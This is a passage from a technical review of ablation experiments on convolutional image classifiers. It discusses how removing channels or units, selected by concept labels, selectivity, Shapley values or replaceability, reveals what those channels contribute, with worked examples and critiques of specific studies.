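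### Comparing photographs with and without snow

A more specific test would remove the channel and compare the effect on ski-resort photographs with visible snow and those without, such as pictures taken in summer. If the channel supplies evidence of snow, removing it should mainly harm classification of the snowy photographs.

Suppose 80 of 100 photographs in a class show snow, and removing the channel makes the network misclassify 20 images that it used to get right. If all 20 are snowy, accuracy falls by 25 points in the snowy group and doesn't change in the other. If 16 are snowy and 4 are not, accuracy falls by 20 points in both groups, and the channel is probably contributing something other than snow. Accuracy for the whole class falls by 20 points either way, so the whole-class accuracy that Bau and colleagues report in their main text can't distinguish the two cases.

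The comparison would be unreliable if the intact network recognized very few ski resorts without snow, because that group would have little accuracy to lose. Comparing photographs to which the intact network gives similar probabilities of "ski resort" would reduce this problem. Snowy photographs also differ from summer ones in brightness, clothing and the presence of skiers. Editing the snow out of a photograph would keep more of the scene constant, but it might leave unnatural traces that affect the network.

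A finer version would switch off the channel only at the positions that show snow, and then, in a separate run, only at an equal number of positions that don't. If most of the damage came from the positions without snow, the label would poorly describe what the channel contributes. This comparison would address the problem that labels depend on peak activity while removal affects the whole map.

The generator experiment comes closer to this kind of control because Bau and colleagues checked the effect on both trees and other objects. For the classifier, they measured the effect on a class that usually contains snow, so we can only infer how the network responds to snow.

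### Activity and functional role

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for saying that a channel represents a concept. The channel has to be active when the network receives examples of the concept, and removing or manipulating the channel has to take away or change the concept's role in the prediction. He concludes that convolutional networks probably learn some human concepts but do not represent them in individual channels.

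Freiesleben argues that network dissection provides weak evidence of shared activity. The best examples in the original work have an IoU of about 30%, and he finds no justification for counting a score of 4% as a match. Even in ResNet, which did best, only a small fraction of channels pass that threshold. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any ResNet channel, while up to 37 channels match "airplane".

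His objection to the 4% threshold is reasonable, since a channel can pass it with most of its strongest activity outside the concept. But he is too pessimistic when he takes an IoU of 30% to mean that the channel and the concept match only to that extent. As the snow example shows, a channel can score 25% with four fifths of its strongest activity on the concept. It would be useful to report that share alongside the IoU.

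To assess the channels' functional role, Freiesleben cites experiments from 2018 that removed one channel at a time. He finds in them an average loss of about 8% on a class, and a loss of 50% in one extreme case. He infers that removing all 37 airplane channels would probably make ResNet only slightly worse at detecting airplanes.

The ski-resort experiment, which he doesn't consider, makes that inference doubtful. Removing 20 channels together reduced accuracy on a class almost to the level of guessing, so small losses from single channels do not imply a small loss from a group. But Bau and colleagues chose those 20 channels because removing them hurt accuracy on the class, not because they shared a label, so the experiment is only a partial answer. Removing all the airplane channels and testing the network on images with and without airplanes would address his claim directly.

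The ski-resort result also gives Freiesleben some support, because his conclusion is about individual channels and the large effects came from groups of 4 and 20. If several channels jointly supply evidence of snow, the network may well use the concept without any one channel representing it. The tree experiment comes closest to meeting both his conditions, since the channels matched trees and removing them erased trees, but it also required removing 20 channels and left almost half the tree pixels. Freiesleben considers the earlier work on generators a strong step in the right direction.

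### Choosing channels by a region of one photograph

A researcher can avoid a fixed list of concepts by marking a region of an image and looking for channels that favour it. *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* does this with the tail of a Birman cat. For each channel in the last stage of a network, the method works backwards from the channel's response to a picture. It then calculates

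R = (energy inside the marked region) / (energy in the whole picture)

where energy is the sum of the squared pixel values. A channel with a high R puts an unusually large share of its energy on the tail.

The ranking came from a single photograph, and the experiment applied it to all the Birman test images. It removed channels in one of three orders, and the table shows the network's probability for "Birman" with 70% of them removed.

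| Order of removal | Probability of "Birman" |
|---|---|
| Highest R first | 0.61 |
| Random, over 50 runs | 0.83 |
| Lowest R first | 0.88 |

The number of removed channels is the same in each case, so the differences must come from which channels were removed. Removing low-R channels first initially had an advantage, but beyond 80% removal it did more damage than removing channels at random.

The result is only weak evidence that the high-R channels detect tails. They might respond to fur, to dark patches or to the cat as a whole. Ranking the channels by how well they match the cat's face or whole body might predict the damage just as well. As with snow, comparing Birman photographs with visible and hidden tails would help. Testing other breeds would show whether the damage is specific to Birmans. Even after 70% of the channels were removed, starting with the most tail-focused, the network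 still gave "Birman" a probability of 0.61, so it doesn't seem to depend heavily on those channels.

The experiment covers only one region of one cat, and the paper is a preprint. One version claims that the gap between the orders would be impossible if channels had no spatial specialization, but the latest version's conclusion is more cautious. The gap shows that the ranking contains useful information, but not what that information is.

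### Choosing channels by their pattern across classes

*ChannelExplorer* looks for channels that seem to contribute little. For a chosen layer, it displays a grid with one row per channel and one column per image, and groups the images by class. Each cell's colour shows how strongly the channel responds to that image, measured by default as the sum of all values above an automatically chosen threshold. A channel that is active on every image of one class and on few others appears as a dark stripe. In a late layer of Inception V3, the top two rows had such stripes for tiger sharks.

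The tool lists the most informative channels first, ranking each channel by the sum of the distances between its responses to each pair of classes. Clicking on a cell lays the channel's map over the photograph, so the user can see whether the channel is active on the animal or elsewhere, such as the border of the image.

*ChannelExplorer* treats a channel with scattered activity and no stripes as one that doesn't contribute to the task. This infers function from activity, and the inference can be wrong even when the grid is accurate. For example, Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had early channels that were important but unselective.

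The choice of images also affects which channels look dispensable. If a user compares five animal classes in a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, a channel with no clear pattern for those five could still be essential for recognizing ambulances. Activity at the image border is a better reason to suspect that a channel isn't needed, since the object is usually elsewhere, but the background there may still help to identify the class. Before ruling out either kind of channel, a researcher would need to remove it and measure the accuracy drop for every class, including those missing from the grid.

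## Removing channels chosen for a feature or a task

Bau and colleagues first chose channels in the church generator that matched trees, then checked whether removing them made trees disappear. Researchers can do the same with a classifier by measuring a property of each channel, such as a stronger response to one orientation or to faces, removing the channels that have it, and comparing the damage with that from removing other channels. Measuring the property first lets them make a prediction that the removal can disprove. If channels that respond more strongly to faces supply information about faces, removing them should harm face recognition more than it harms building recognition, and more than removing other channels does.

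### Comparing the damage with a control

Let F be a set of face-preferring channels and C a control set, meaning the same number of other channels from the same layer. If D(F, faces) is the drop in accuracy on faces after removing F, the effect specific to faces is

E = [ D(F, faces) − D(F, other) ] − [ D(C, faces) − D(C, other) ]

where "other" stands for images without faces. Suppose removing F costs 20 points on faces and 6 on other images, while removing C costs 8 and 5. Then E = 14 − 3 = 11 points. The first bracket takes out the damage that F does to every kind of image. The second corrects for the fragility of face recognition, which suffers 3 points more than other tasks even when the removed channels have nothing to do with faces.

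This is better evidence of a semantic role than the 20-point drop alone, since removing any important channels could cause such a drop. The label also wasn't chosen after seeing the damage, as it was for the houses and trees in the ski-resort experiment.

### Orientation-selective channels

Orientation is an obvious property to test, since the textbook account says that early layers detect edges. To measure it, a researcher can show the network striped patterns at several angles θ and record a channel's average response r(θ) to each. One common index from neuroscience is

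O = | Σ r(θ) · e^(2iθ) | / Σ r(θ)

The formula treats each response as an arrow whose length is the response and whose direction is twice the angle of the stripes. It doubles the angle because stripes look the same after a 180° turn. It then adds the arrows and divides the length of the result by the sum of the arrows' lengths. A channel with responses of 8, 2, 0 and 2 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° scores 8/12, or 0.67. A channel that responds equally at every angle scores 0.

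Ukita (2018) removed channels according to their orientation selectivity. According to Leavitt and Morcos's summary, removing highly orientation-selective channels reduced accuracy more than removing channels with low selectivity. Orientation selectivity also correlated with how well networks did on new images. Leavitt and Morcos give the direction of these effects but not their size or the layers involved.

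Ukita's result contrasts with the one for class selectivity, where removing the more selective channels harmed overall performance no more than removing the less selective ones. The two results are compatible because edges at a given angle occur in photographs of almost every class, so an orientation-selective channel can help with many classes and have low class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos point out that orientation is much less abstract than class, and they take Ukita's result as evidence that some kinds of selectivity matter.

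Greater damage from removing these channels doesn't show that the network was using them for orientation, because they might also be the most active channels in their layer or have the largest weights in the next. A sharper test would remove the channels that prefer vertical edges in one run and those that prefer horizontal edges in another. If the network uses these channels for orientation, the first removal should reduce accuracy more on pictures of fences and tower blocks, and the second on pictures of staircases and shelves.

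The index can also miss channels that clearly respond to orientation. A channel that detects grids might have responses of 6, 0, 6 and 0 at the same four angles. Doubling the angles makes the arrows for 0° and 90° point in opposite directions, so they cancel and the channel scores 0. The channel would be placed in the low-selectivity group, and removing that group would also remove some information about orientation.

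VGG-16 has channels tuned to orientation in its middle layers as well, but only removing them would show whether the classifier depends on them.

### Colour, texture and shape

Much of the evidence on texture and shape comes from changing the image instead of the network. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. A network that classifies this image as an elephant has relied on texture. They concluded that networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, whereas people rely mainly on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this, using controlled suppression of features.

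The debate over shape and texture is about what the whole network relies on. A network could compute an object's shape in some of its channels and still classify by texture when the two conflict, so its classification of an image of a cat with elephant skin doesn't show what any particular layer encodes.

Removing channels could connect the two questions. Colour is the easiest case, because we can work out from a first-layer filter's weights how it should respond to a greyscale picture. The red, green and blue values at each position in the picture are equal. If the filter's three weights at every position add up to zero, as they would in a filter that purely contrasts colours, the weighted sum is zero and the channel outputs the constant max(0, b), where b is its bias. Removing the channel then loses no information about the picture.

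Network Dissection examined an AlexNet in which 36 of the 96 channels in conv1 matched colours. If these channels supply colour information, removing them should reduce accuracy more on colour photographs than on greyscale copies, and the gap should be larger than after removing 36 other channels from conv1. If accuracy fell equally on both kinds of image, the channels would have to supply something besides colour, such as edges or brightness.

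To separate texture from shape, the researcher could cut each photograph into tiles and shuffle them, which keeps the texture inside each tile but breaks up the outline. Channels that supply shape should matter less on the shuffled images, because little shape remains. Even with every channel in place, the network recognizes fewer shuffled images, so the control set is essential.

### Faces and objects in one network

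Removing channels by task starts with a network trained on two tasks. In *Why Are Face and Object Processing Segregated in the Human Brain?*, Dobs, Kell and colleagues (2019) began with two separate copies of VGG16. They trained one to tell 1,000 people apart by their faces and the other to recognize 600 kinds of object. They then trained a simple classifier on the activity in each network's second-to-last layer to sort new images into ten new categories, where guessing is right 10% of the time.

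| Network trained on | New objects | New faces |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 88% | 65% |
| Faces | 50% | 100% |

Each network did better on its own kind of image, so the two tasks favour different features. Even so, a single network that shared every layer except the output between the tasks was almost as accurate as the separate networks. It scored 93.99% on faces, against 94.60% for the face network, and 55.37% on objects, against 57.22% for the object network.

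Dobs and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either the network used shared features that worked well enough for both tasks, or its filters had become divided between the tasks without being designed that way. The intact network would perform equally well in either case, so its accuracy can't be used to decide between them.

Removing filters can. Suppose a researcher ranks the filters in one layer by how much each matters to faces, ranks them again by how much each matters to objects, and removes the top group from each list in turn. With a common pool, the two lists would overlap and either removal would harm both tasks. With divided filters, the losses might look like these invented figures:

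| Filters removed | Accuracy lost on faces | Accuracy lost on objects |
|---|---|---|
| Most important to faces | 30 points | 2 points |
| Most important to objects | 3 points | 25 points |

Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which removing set A harms only task A and removing set B harms only task B. The first row alone would be a single dissociation, which could occur because face recognition is easier to disrupt, so that any damage of that size would lower it by 30 points and barely affect object recognition. The second row rules this out, because there object recognition gets worse and face recognition doesn't.

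In their later paper *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues removed the filters most important to each task at each layer of a network trained on both tasks. They conclude that networks develop functional specialization without anyone building it in.

The small losses on the other task are the informative result, since removing filters chosen for their importance to one task is expected to cause a large loss on that task. The result is also better evidence about tasks than about features. A filter that helps to tell people apart might respond to eyes, hairlines or skin tone, and one that only detects that a face is present might rank low, because this network's face task is to identify people.

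The 2019 experiment gives some indirect evidence about depth. Dobs and colleagues trained seven networks that shared layers up to some point, then split into a face branch and an object branch. Only the three that split latest, after the fifth pooling step or one of the two fully connected layers, did significantly worse than the separate networks, by 1.3 to 1.9 points on objects and about half a point on faces. Separate branches therefore help a little near the output but not measurably before it. This doesn't show where a shared network separates the tasks, because a network that divides its own filters early would also gain nothing from an early split.

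### Units for faces, bodies, scenes and words

The network for faces and objects was trained on the two as separate tasks. Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, instead used a network that learned without labels. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, while keeping the dimensions of its output as independent as possible.

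They then borrowed a procedure from brain imaging. They showed the network a standard set of pictures and used a statistical test to find units that responded more strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words than to the other pictures. (These are called units rather than channels because some were in fully connected layers.) Deeper layers tended to have a larger share of selective units, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between depth and share. Even so, a single late layer contained units of all four kinds.

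This network has no class outputs, so Prince and colleagues trained a linear readout on its last hidden layer to recognize the 1,000 ImageNet classes. On average, the right class was among its top five predictions 61.5% of the time. They then set all the face-selective units in the network to zero, measured the loss of accuracy in every class, and did the same for each of the other three groups.

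Removing the face units lowered top-5 accuracy by 53.2 points on the ten classes that depended most on them, while removing the scene units raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues used separate images to pick the ten classes and to measure the loss, which avoids the selection problem in many "largest class drop" results. They report similar patterns for the other groups, which makes this a double dissociation. Over all 1,000 classes, the losses from removing face units and from removing scene units had a correlation of −0.21, so classes that lost more accuracy from one removal tended to lose slightly less from the other.

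ImageNet has no "face" class. Removing the face units most impaired recognition of several dog breeds, along with "seat belt" and "cradle", whose photographs often contain people. That fits the label reasonably well, if it covers dogs' faces too. The word units are harder to explain. Removing them did the most harm to recognition of insects, and also of objects such as padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. Prince and colleagues suggest that ImageNet may contain too little text to reveal the units' preference for words, or that letters and insects have thin lines in common. If the second suggestion is right, "word unit" misdescribes what these units contribute, even though the test that selected them worked as intended.

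As a control, Prince and colleagues removed random units, taking the same number from each layer. The damage then no longer varied meaningfully from class to class, so the number of missing units didn't explain why the earlier damage was specific to dogs or seat belts.

They also found that the more strongly a class activated a group of units before removal, the more accuracy it tended to lose afterwards. The average correlation was −0.57, which is useful for prediction but leaves about two thirds of the variation between classes unexplained. With random units, the correlation was close to zero.

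Most of these removals covered all layers at once, so they don't show at which depth the face units matter. Removing face units only from the first fully connected layer gave a correlation of −0.60, about as strong as when they were removed everywhere. Silencing them only in the five convolutional layers sharply reduced the first fully connected layer's response to faces compared with other images, so the earlier face units seem to feed the later ones.

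Janini (2025) later examined the same kind of tuning in a newer network, a self-supervised ResNet-50, and found support for the idea that face and scene features can arise without labels, along with specific shortcomings. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (2025) criticizes earlier studies of category selectivity for often covering only a few categories. Four groups of units are a small sample of what a network with 1,000 classes must distinguish.

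### Clothing-related units

Units can also be grouped by how their labels are related. In *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Massidda and Bacciu used WordNet, a database that links English nouns by relations such as "a jersey is a shirt". They labeled units in the last two convolutional and three fully connected layers of an AlexNet trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene. They then linked units in successive layers if the units' labels had similar meanings. One resulting group contained 27 units with six labels: clothing, garment, trouser, sweater, shirt and jersey.

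Massidda and Bacciu removed all 27 units in the group and measured top-5 accuracy on every scene. For comparison, they did a separate run removing only the units labeled "jersey", the group's most common label. The table lists the five scenes with the largest accuracy losses in each run, in percentage points.

| Scene | All 27 units | "Jersey" units only |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing store | 8 | 5 |
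| Gift shop | 6 | 5 |
| Dressing room | 5 | – |
| Fabric store | 3 | 4 |
| Closet | 3 | – |
| Hardware store | – | 3 |
| Castle | – | 2 |

After the full removal, four of the five scenes have an obvious connection with clothes. Even if 20 of the 365 scenes counted as related to clothing, a random choice of five would include at least four of them only about three times in 100,000. A chance match is more likely than that, because similar scenes tend to be damaged together whatever the cause, but the match between labels and damage is still the best part of this evidence.

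The effect is modest. Massidda and Bacciu call such units pivotal for related tasks, which seems too strong for a loss of at most 8 points. The smallest losses in the table may amount to only a few photographs.

Their control is also weak evidence, because the jersey units are a subset of the 27, and removing fewer units should usually do less damage, whatever they respond to. Removing 27 units with unrelated labels from the same layers would have been more informative. So would removing a second group, such as units for animals, and checking that clothing stores were unaffected.

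### Does the selection measure capture the feature?

The clothing labels also depend on an unusual measure. Massidda and Bacciu marked the 0.5% of positions where each unit was most active, then calculated what share of a concept's positions fell inside that region. Suppose a unit's region has 100 positions, and jerseys cover 10 positions in all the images, 8 of them inside the region. The unit's score for "jersey" is 80%, although 92 of the 100 positions in its region show something else. They chose this measure because it picks up units that respond to several concepts. However, removing a "jersey unit" may mostly remove information about other things.

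Prince and colleagues' statistical test has a different weakness, which they showed by running it on a network with random, untrained weights. The test classified 14.6% of the units in the first fully connected layer as selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, compared with 35.7% after training. The untrained network had not learned these categories, so those units must have been responding to simpler differences between the sets of pictures, such as contrast or outline. On a second set of pictures with different colours and objects, only the trained units kept their selectivity. Any study that selects channels by a property could run this check before removing them.

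### Matching the controls for activity

Removing an equal number of random units can be too weak a control if those units are less active. Suppose 100 face units have an average value of 4 on photographs of dogs, and 100 random units from the same layer have an average of 1. Removing the face units takes away four times as much activity. Recognition of dogs might then drop further just because more activity is missing, not because the missing units respond to faces. Prince and colleagues matched their random units for number in each layer but not for activity.

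This matters less for their argument, since they regard strong activity as a sign of functional importance. They suggest that strong activity indicates importance partly because a ReLU passes on only positive values. But the claim that units active on dogs matter for recognizing dogs is weaker than the claim that these units supply facial features. Supporting the second claim would require control units that are equally active on dogs but don't prefer faces. If removing the control units did the same damage, the preference for faces would add nothing to the explanation.

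Other results give reason to doubt that selectivity alone predicts importance. Kanda (2020), in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, reports that deleting object-selective units improved classification. Networks did better with a mixture of selective and unselective units, however, so Kanda doesn't conclude that selective units are useless. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, used ablation to test whether networks rely on the highly selective units that linear classifiers identify as important, and argue against inferring causal relevance from those classifiers.

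Matching control channels to the selected ones by activity is harder than matching them by number, because two channels with the same average activity can behave very differently. A channel that has a value of 10 on 5% of images and 0 on the rest averages 0.5, and so does one that has a value of 0.5 on every image. Setting the first to zero removes a strong signal from a few images, while setting the second to zero only shifts the next layer's sums by a constant. Control channels should therefore resemble the selected ones in both their average activity and how it varies from image to image. Where a layer has too few such channels, the comparison will be approximate.

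## Testing whether other channels can take over

Comparing selected channels with well-matched controls can still be misleading if other channels in the layer can take over for the selected channels but not for the controls. Removing the selected channels may then do less damage than removing the controls, regardless of what the selected channels encode. Researchers check for substitutes by removing channels in combination or by trying to reconstruct a missing channel from those that remain.

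### Two channels with the same feature

Suppose two channels, A and B, both respond to wheels, and the network needs only one of them to recognize trucks. Removing either one alone doesn't change accuracy on trucks, but removing both lowers it by 30 points. Neither channel would appear to matter in a survey that restores each channel before removing the next.

What the survey misses is the interaction, which is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages:

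I(A,B) = D(A,B) − D(A) − D(B) = 30 − 0 − 0 = 30

A positive interaction means that each channel can at least partly make up for the loss of the other. The interaction can also be negative. If A responds to wheels, B responds to cargo beds, and the network needs both to recognize a truck, then it loses 30 points when either channel is removed and the same 30 when both are. The interaction is 30 − 30 − 30 = −30.

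A Shapley value turns such results into one number per channel. It comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. The experimenter removes the channels in every possible order and averages the extra damage done by removing each one. If A is removed first, its removal does no damage and removing B then does 30 points of damage. The figures swap if B is removed first. Each channel therefore gets (0 + 30) / 2 = 15 points, and the two values add up to the full 30.

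For n channels, the formula is

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ_S [ V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S) ] / C(n−1, |S|)

where V(S) is the network's performance with only the channels in S switched on. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out channel i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets with the same size as S.

The wheel and cargo-bed channels also get 15 points each, although neither can replace the other. Readers therefore need to consider a Shapley value together with the damage from removing the channel alone, which is 0 for a duplicate and 30 for a channel that no other can replace.

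Testing pairs is not always enough. With three copies of the wheel channel, removing any one or two of them causes no loss, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Each copy still has a Shapley value of 10 points, because the calculation includes the orders in which the other two have already been removed.

### Shapley values for 17,216 filters

Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute for a large network because the number of possible sets of channels doubles with each added channel. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated these values for the 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 network trained on ImageNet. They replaced each removed filter's output with its mean and did not retrain the network.

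They sampled random orders in which to remove the filters. To save time, they counted all further removals as harmless once performance fell below a threshold, and they stopped sampling a filter once it was clearly inside or outside the top 100. In a smaller network, the second shortcut cut the number of samples from around 100,000 to under 10,000 for most filters.

Ghorbani and Zou estimated the values on half of ImageNet's validation images and kept the other half for testing.

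| Filters removed | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The 10 with the highest Shapley values | 38% |
| The 20 with the highest Shapley values | 8% |
| 20 at random | No change |

Twenty filters are about one in 860, so the network depends heavily on a very small part of its filters. These filters are probably not duplicates, because the method gives duplicates little credit in a large network. Suppose the network stops working once a tenth of its filters are missing. If filters are removed in random order, a filter without a duplicate has a 10% chance of being among that first tenth, where its removal does visible damage. Removing one of two duplicates does visible damage only if it is among the first tenth and the other is already gone, which happens about 0.5% of the time. Each duplicate therefore gets a twentieth of the credit of a unique filter, compared with half in the two-channel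 example.

Ghorbani and Zou also calculated filters' values for single classes, using the share of a class's images that the network recognized. In the four classes they present (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the filters with the highest values did more damage than removing the filters that had looked most important when removed one at a time. For carousels, removing ten filters reduced accuracy to 20%. Four classes are a small sample, but the comparison supports the point that single removals overlook filters whose loss matters in combination.

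The filters that contributed most to overall accuracy tended to be in early layers, while class-specific filters were more common in late layers. That fits the textbook account, though the procedure may exaggerate the contrast. Before ranking filters for a class, Ghorbani and Zou excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. If many of those were in early layers, excluding them would by itself shift the class rankings towards late layers. The exclusion also helps explain why removing class-specific filters left overall accuracy intact.

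### Removing neurons in order of information

Cumulative ablation is a way to look for substitutes that takes less computation. Amjad and colleagues chose it over removing neurons one at a time because most networks have far more neurons than they need, so losing one rarely changes anything. In the fully connected networks described earlier, they ranked neurons by measures such as mutual information with the class, then removed more and more of them from the top or the bottom of the list.

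Two layers of their CIFAR-10 networks gave quite different results.

| Hidden layer | Neurons | Removals that destroy classification | Neurons that suffice for full performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 250 | About 70 | The same 70 |
| Fourth | 500 | About 250 | About 100 |

In the third layer, only about 70 neurons seem to be active, which would explain why the network fails without them and works with them alone. The fourth layer has spare capacity that removing single neurons would not have revealed. A hundred of its neurons are enough for the network to work, but the network can still classify to some extent without the layer's 100 most informative neurons.

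Removing neurons in ranked order can mislead when the ranking mixes layers. In a digit network trained with dropout, Amjad and colleagues ranked the neurons of both hidden layers together, and removing the least informative ones first did more damage than removing neurons at random. Most of the least informative neurons were in the first layer, which everything later depends on. When they ranked each layer separately, the most informative neurons generally mattered most. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses in the pooled data. The pooled correlation from Morcos and colleagues also mixes layers.

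Ranking neurons one by one misses how their information combines. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two neurons where the class is "yes" exactly when one is on and the other off. Neither neuron alone carries any information about the class, but together they determine it, which is called synergy. A ranking by individual information would put both neurons last, even though removing either would destroy the pair's information about the class. Two identical, informative neurons would both rank near the top, even though the network could manage with one.

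*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) presents cumulative ablation as a way to form hypotheses about redundancy and synergy in a layer. The method needs one number per neuron, while a full analysis would need a calculation for every subset of neurons. It can only suggest hypotheses because a flat ablation curve could come from either duplicate or inactive neurons, and telling these apart takes further measurements. The results are also less clear for networks with batch normalization, which include most modern convolutional networks.

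### Task information and peer overlap

In 2026, Safaai and colleagues separated two properties that importance scores tend to mix. One is how much a channel's activity is related to the task. The other is replaceability, or how far other channels in the same layer can supply what it supplied. They trained three convolutional networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) on CIFAR-100, five times each, and measured every channel on 5,000 training images.

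For task information, they took the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and calculated how closely this margin followed the channel's average activity from image to image. On the other side, they used two measures. Input capture is high if the channel's output varies strongly with what the layer receives. Peer overlap is the average information that the channel shares with each other channel in its layer:

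R(i) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ_{j ≠ i} [ −½ · log(1 − ρᵢⱼ²) ]

Here N is the number of channels in the layer and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between channels i and j over all images and positions. A peer adds nothing if the correlation is 0, about 0.14 if it is 0.5, and 1.96 if it is 0.99. Because the correlation is squared, a peer that falls whenever the channel rises counts as much as one that rises and falls with it.

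Averaging over all peers can hide a near-perfect substitute. In a layer of 512 channels, a channel that has a correlation of 0.99 with one peer and no relation to the rest scores 1.96 / 511, or 0.0038. A channel with a correlation of 0.1 with every peer scores 0.0050. The second channel looks more replaceable, but if its peers also have correlations of 0.1 with one another, all 511 together could reproduce only about a tenth of its variation. Peer overlap is therefore a rough guide to whether other channels can take over.

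Within layers of the trained networks, the average rank correlation between input capture and task information was 0.012. Peer overlap had a correlation of about 0.05 with a second task score that ranks channels almost exactly as task information does. Knowing how informative a channel is about the task therefore gives a researcher almost no indication of whether the layer has a substitute for it.

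This separation develops during training. In networks with random weights, input capture and task information were correlated at about 0.7. In ResNet-18 the correlation fell to 0.39 within ten epochs and ended at 0.22, and in VGG-16 it ended at 0.02. Safaai and colleagues attribute the gap between ResNet-18's final value and the average of 0.012 to differences in the saved networks and in how they combined the results.

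Some of the near-zero correlation could come from poor measurement. When Safaai and colleagues estimated task information with a more flexible method, the channels ranked very differently, with average correlations between the two rankings of only 0.02 to 0.10. A score that changes this much with the estimation method might look unrelated to almost anything. The high correlation before training shows that the measures can detect a relationship, but it doesn't show how accurate they are after training.

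The margin also defines the task narrowly. A channel that responds to only one of 100 classes will correlate only weakly with a margin calculated over all images, even if recognizing that class depends heavily on the channel. When Safaai and colleagues used class labels instead of the margin, the correlation with input capture was still only 0.095.

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-100. A newer design, ConvNeXt-T, showed a weaker separation when tested on 100 ImageNet classes. The correlation was 0.154, which is still low, but three trained copies of one modern network are too few to show how general the finding is.

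### Rebuilding a channel from eight others

A correlation shows only that a substitute might exist. To test whether one does, Safaai and colleagues took 2,720 channels from early, middle and late layers, removed each one without retraining, and measured how much the loss rose. They then replaced the missing channel with a weighted sum of eight other channels in the layer, using the calibration images to choose the weights that made the sum follow the missing channel as closely as possible.

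The share of the damage recovered is

(rise after removal − rise after replacement) / (rise after removal)

If removal raises the loss by 0.010 and the substitute reduces the rise to 0.003, the recovery is 70%. This ratio means little when removal barely raises the loss, so the results include only removals that raised it by more than a set threshold.

| Loss rose by more than | Cases in which the substitute helped | Median recovery |
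|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 80.8% | 66.6% |
| 0.001 | 84.3% | 68.7% |
| 0.005 | 89.9% | 79.9% |

Safaai and colleagues treat a rise of more than 0.001 as nontrivial. In most of those cases, then, the layer still held much of what the network had lost. This was true of a larger share of the most damaging removals.

The trained network was not using that information, or the removal would have done less damage. Suppose two identical channels both have the value 5, and a filter in the next layer multiplies one by 2 and the other by 3, so the sum is 25. Removing the first channel lowers the sum to 15, even though its copy is still there. Changing the remaining weight from 3 to 5 would restore the sum. The substitute in the experiment makes a similar correction from outside the network. High recovery therefore means that other channels could take over, given suitable weights, whereas low damage from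 the removal itself means that the network already works without the channel.

Part of the recovery might come simply from restoring a channel's average value. If the removals set channels to zero before batch normalization, they may leave a constant behind. A substitute with roughly the right average would then undo some of the damage without supplying any information about the image. Replacing each channel with its own mean would show how much of the recovery this explains.

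Their other results suggest that information does affect recovery. Recovery was higher where the eight peers reproduced the channel more accurately (a correlation of 0.423), and it correlated less strongly with task information (0.225). Among channels with similar task information, recovery's correlation with accurate reproduction was 0.218, while its correlations with input capture and task information were close to zero.

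These correlations are modest, and the correlations with damage from the removal itself are weaker. Ranking channels by low input capture gave a correlation of 0.125 with low damage, which rose to 0.171 when the ranking also accounted for how well a small group of peers could reproduce each channel. Input capture and peer overlap together explained less than 4% of the variation in damage within layers. When Safaai and colleagues compared pairs of channels with equal input capture, removing the one with more peer overlap did less damage in 55.3% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. On these figures, replaceability does influence the damage, but most of the variation remains unexplained.

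The pruning tests support the same conclusion, with exceptions. In all three designs, removing channels according to the best replaceability-based score preserved more accuracy after brief retraining than using the best task-based score. In VGG-16, however, removing channels with small weights worked better than either, and in a wider comparison so did removing channels at random.

### Near-duplicates early, spread support late

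For each channel, Safaai and colleagues also looked for the smallest group of other channels in its layer that could reproduce it almost as well (within 5%) as the whole layer could. They tried groups of up to ten channels.

| | Layers nearest the input | Deepest layers |
|---|---|---|
| One peer is enough | 28–48% of channels | – |
| The search reaches the limit of ten | – | 67–78% of channels |
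| Average size of the group | About 1.5 | About 7 to 8 |

They conclude that early channels often have a single near-duplicate, whereas support for a late channel is spread over many others. The claim about early channels is less secure because the criterion is relative. If the whole layer can explain only 20% of a channel's variation, a single peer that explains 19% passes the test, even though it is far from a duplicate.

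Some overlap among early channels is also unavoidable. The first layer of VGG-16 has 64 filters, and each computes a weighted sum of the same 27 numbers, from 3 by 3 positions in three colours. Before the ReLU, at most 27 of the channels can therefore vary independently, and the rest must be weighted sums of those, plus a constant. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar brightness, so the outputs of any two filters that respond to overall brightness will be strongly correlated.

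Training adds to the pattern in later layers. Across six layers of ResNet-18, the average group grew from 3.1 peers with random weights to 4.3 after 100 epochs, and the share of channels at the limit of ten rose from 7% to 20%. Depth and width alone therefore don't explain the spread, because training doesn't change them.

Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*. They measured the information that groups of neurons hold jointly and found mostly redundancy in the first layer and mostly synergy in the last. Safaai and colleagues likewise found that in layers closer to the output, groups of three channels held more task information that was not available from any pair of them.

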